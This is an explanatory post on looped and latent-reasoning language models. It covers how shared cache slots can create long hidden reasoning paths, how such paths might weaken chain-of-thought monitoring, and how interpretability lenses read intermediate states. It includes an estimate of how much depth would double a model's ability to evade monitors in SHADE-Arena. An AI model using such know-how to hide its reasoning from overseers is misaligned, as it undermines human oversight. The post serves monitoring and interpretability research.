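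When loops share cache slots, an earlier loop can read what a later loop wrote for the previous token. This couldn't happen if each loop had its own cache. Suppose a model runs eight loops per token and has four slots, with loops 1 and 5 both using slot 1. When the model starts on the next token, slot 1 holds the entry from loop 5, so loop 1 can read it.

| Token | What happens | Loops along the path so far |
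|---|---|---|
| A | Loops 1 to 4 work on a result, and loop 5 stores it in slot 1 | 4 |
| B | Loop 1 reads A's slot 1, loops 1 to 4 continue the work, and loop 5 stores the new result | 8 |
| C | Loop 1 reads B's slot 1, loops 1 to 4 continue, and loop 5 stores the result | 12 |

Each token adds four loops to the hidden path. With four layers in the loop, 1,000 tokens allow a path of about 16,000 layer steps, so a limit of eight loops per token doesn't limit the hidden reasoning in a long answer. With separate caches, the longest path through the loop would be 32 layer steps, however long the text.

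The long path also depends on the order of processing. Software usually runs a whole prompt through loop 1 before any position starts loop 2. In that case, loop 1 can't read another position's loop 5 output, because that output doesn't exist yet. The long path then exists only among generated tokens, so filler in the prompt doesn't lengthen it.

Geiping and colleagues turned on cache sharing only after training, so their model could not learn to use the path back to earlier layers. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, the model scored 5.86 with four shared cache slots and about 5.7 without sharing, with a standard error of about 0.4. Sharing therefore did no measurable harm, but the score doesn't show that the model reasoned along this path. A model trained one token at a time with a shared cache might learn to do so.

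They also tried starting each token from the previous token's final state instead of a random one. In principle, this adds another long hidden path for passing on results. But in their examples, the state settled into much the same pattern wherever it started, so this path may carry very little.

### The dispute over Astra

One open question about OpenAI's Astra is whether its loops share a cache. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an article in The Information, a technology publication, that described Astra as a looped transformer similar to Geiping and colleagues' model. According to the article, OpenAI limits looping to keep the chain of thought legible.

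OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the same statement, he called the reporting confused but neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops its layers. He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture.

Pachocki's statement doesn't specify the number of layers or loops, or whether the depth is for one token or a whole answer. If Astra's loops share a cache, the two depths could be very different. Ryan Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops, perhaps with a little fine-tuning. The post's guess is that Astra has three or four loops.

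If Astra's depth is close to GPT-4's, looping may be no more worrying than adding layers. The post cites an argument that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model. One reason to agree is that, with a separate cache for each loop, a 64-layer model with the same weights in its upper and lower halves would compute exactly what the looped model computes. Looping therefore can't add abilities that a standard model of the same depth and width couldn't have in principle.

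But training may not find those weights, and a looped model can return to facts stored in its lower layers without second copies higher up. Looping might therefore improve hidden reasoning more than the depth figure suggests. The small models that shared weights between layers learned to combine facts that ordinary models couldn't, which supports this, as does the success of back-patching.

However, some of the models with shared weights still failed when a newly taught fact came second. A looped model also has fewer weights to store facts in than an ordinary model of the same depth. Geiping and colleagues' model answered 38.2% of one set of science questions correctly, and 49.2% when the prompt supplied a relevant fact. They concluded that it reasons well about its context but has stored relatively few facts.

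Astra's scores rose both on questions about remembered facts and on puzzles that supply everything in the prompt, so they don't show whether repeated access to facts caused the improvement. A better test would be to train a looped and an ordinary model of the same depth on the same text, then compare them on such puzzles and on questions whose second fact is rare. If the looped model did much better on the questions but about the same on the puzzles, repeated access to facts would be the likely cause.

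Even doubling the depth may matter. The post cites experiments in which open models with 1.3 times as many layers had twice the time horizon without chain of thought. At that rate, doubling the number of layers would make the horizon about six times as long. The post gives the 1.3 figure with little confidence and predicts that extra loops would help less than extra layers. It also cites Joey Yudelson's rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors in the SHADE-Arena test.

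Overall, the author still worries more about looped models, because their depth is easier to change. A developer can train a model with few loops and run it with more later. Geiping and colleagues' model, which was trained with an average of 32 loops, also worked with 64. However, the post's literature survey suggests that the largest looped models use only two to four loops. An AI model wrote that survey, and the author hadn't read most of the papers in it.

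### Reading looped and latent states

Geiping and colleagues trained their model with random loop counts, so its output layers learned to decode the state after almost any number of loops. A researcher can therefore stop after loop 5 and see the model's actual prediction at that point. In an ordinary transformer, the output layer isn't trained to decode the state after an intermediate layer, such as layer 20.

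*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) uses both kinds of readout on this model to look for intermediate steps in its reasoning. It unrolls the loops into one long stack of layers and applies the logit lens and a "coda lens", which uses the model's own output layers. Both lenses are less suited to states inside a loop, because the output layers were trained only on states from the end of a loop. Both also decode each state as a prediction of the next token, so when the model adds three numbers, it could hold the sum of the first two in a form that neither lens detects.

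Geiping and colleagues plotted the state's path from loop to loop along the six directions in which the states varied most. For most tokens, the state quickly settled at a fixed point. For the "3" in a word problem about a three-egg omelette, it orbited, and for "wrong" in a request for help with building a bomb, it drifted steadily in one direction. They suggest that the model may use orbits to help with arithmetic and drift to count loops. These are guesses based on the shapes of the paths, since the researchers didn't test whether changing an orbit changed the answer.

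Hao and colleagues stopped Coconut's latent steps early and made the model continue in words. In one ProsQA puzzle, the model had to choose among four categories that Alex might belong to. After one vector, it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reached through "grimpus", another of the four categories. Hao and colleagues conclude that the vectors keep several routes open at once, as in a breadth-first search. The probabilities show that the model hadn't committed to lempus. But models without any vectors solved almost as many ProsQA puzzles, so the high accuracy can't depend on a search carried out in the vectors.

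DiffusionGemma's intermediate states are easier to translate because each vector it passes on is a blend of token embeddings. Engels and colleagues found early signs that the model doesn't always reason in text order and sometimes spreads a token or a whole sequence over several positions. Someone reading a draft from left to right could therefore misjudge which part the model settled first. In the researchers' tests, monitoring worked about as well for DiffusionGemma as for the corresponding Gemma 4 model.

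### Whether repeated weights make tracing easier

A looped model has fewer weights to study. In Geiping and colleagues' model, an explanation of one attention head in the loop applies to all 32 passes through it. Researchers might also be able to train one set of features for the whole loop, instead of one for each of 128 layers. The cache experiment is encouraging here. The model did not do noticeably worse when one pass read entries from another, so the states in different passes must have a fairly similar format.

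The computation is no shorter. An attribution graph would still have to cover all 132 layers, and the same feature could appear in it up to 32 times, with a different role each time. If each loop made a tenth of the influence passing through it untraceable, about 3% would still be traceable after 32 loops. To test what an attention head does in loop 7, a researcher has to change its output in that loop alone, because deleting the head from the weights removes it from every loop.

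For many tokens, the graph may not need to include every loop. If a token's state has settled after ten loops, the later ones can be left out with little loss. In Geiping and colleagues' examples, however, the state took longest to settle at the key words of the question, which an investigator would most want to explain.

### What is lost without a token between steps

A researcher who changes 36 to 35 in a written solution knows what the change means, but it's hard to make an equally precise change to Coconut's vectors because they have no agreed meaning. A researcher can add noise to a vector or swap in one from another problem, but if the answer changes, it may be unclear which part of the vector was responsible. The latent steps also involve no sampling, so there are no alternative next steps to compare unless the researcher creates them.

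Latent steps have one advantage for tracing. Each step passes its vector directly to the next, with no sampling in between to separate their attribution graphs. Hao and colleagues' training method depends on gradients flowing through these vectors. A researcher could therefore measure how an early feature affects the final answer across all six vectors in a single graph, though the graph would be long and its features harder to name than words.

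A full-bandwidth transformer still produces text that people can read and edit. But replacing a word doesn't change the vector that accompanies it, which has to be edited separately. If a researcher changes 36 to 35 in the text, the vector may still contain 36. If the model then gives its original answer, the researcher can't tell from the text whether it ignored the edit, corrected it, or took the old number from the vector.
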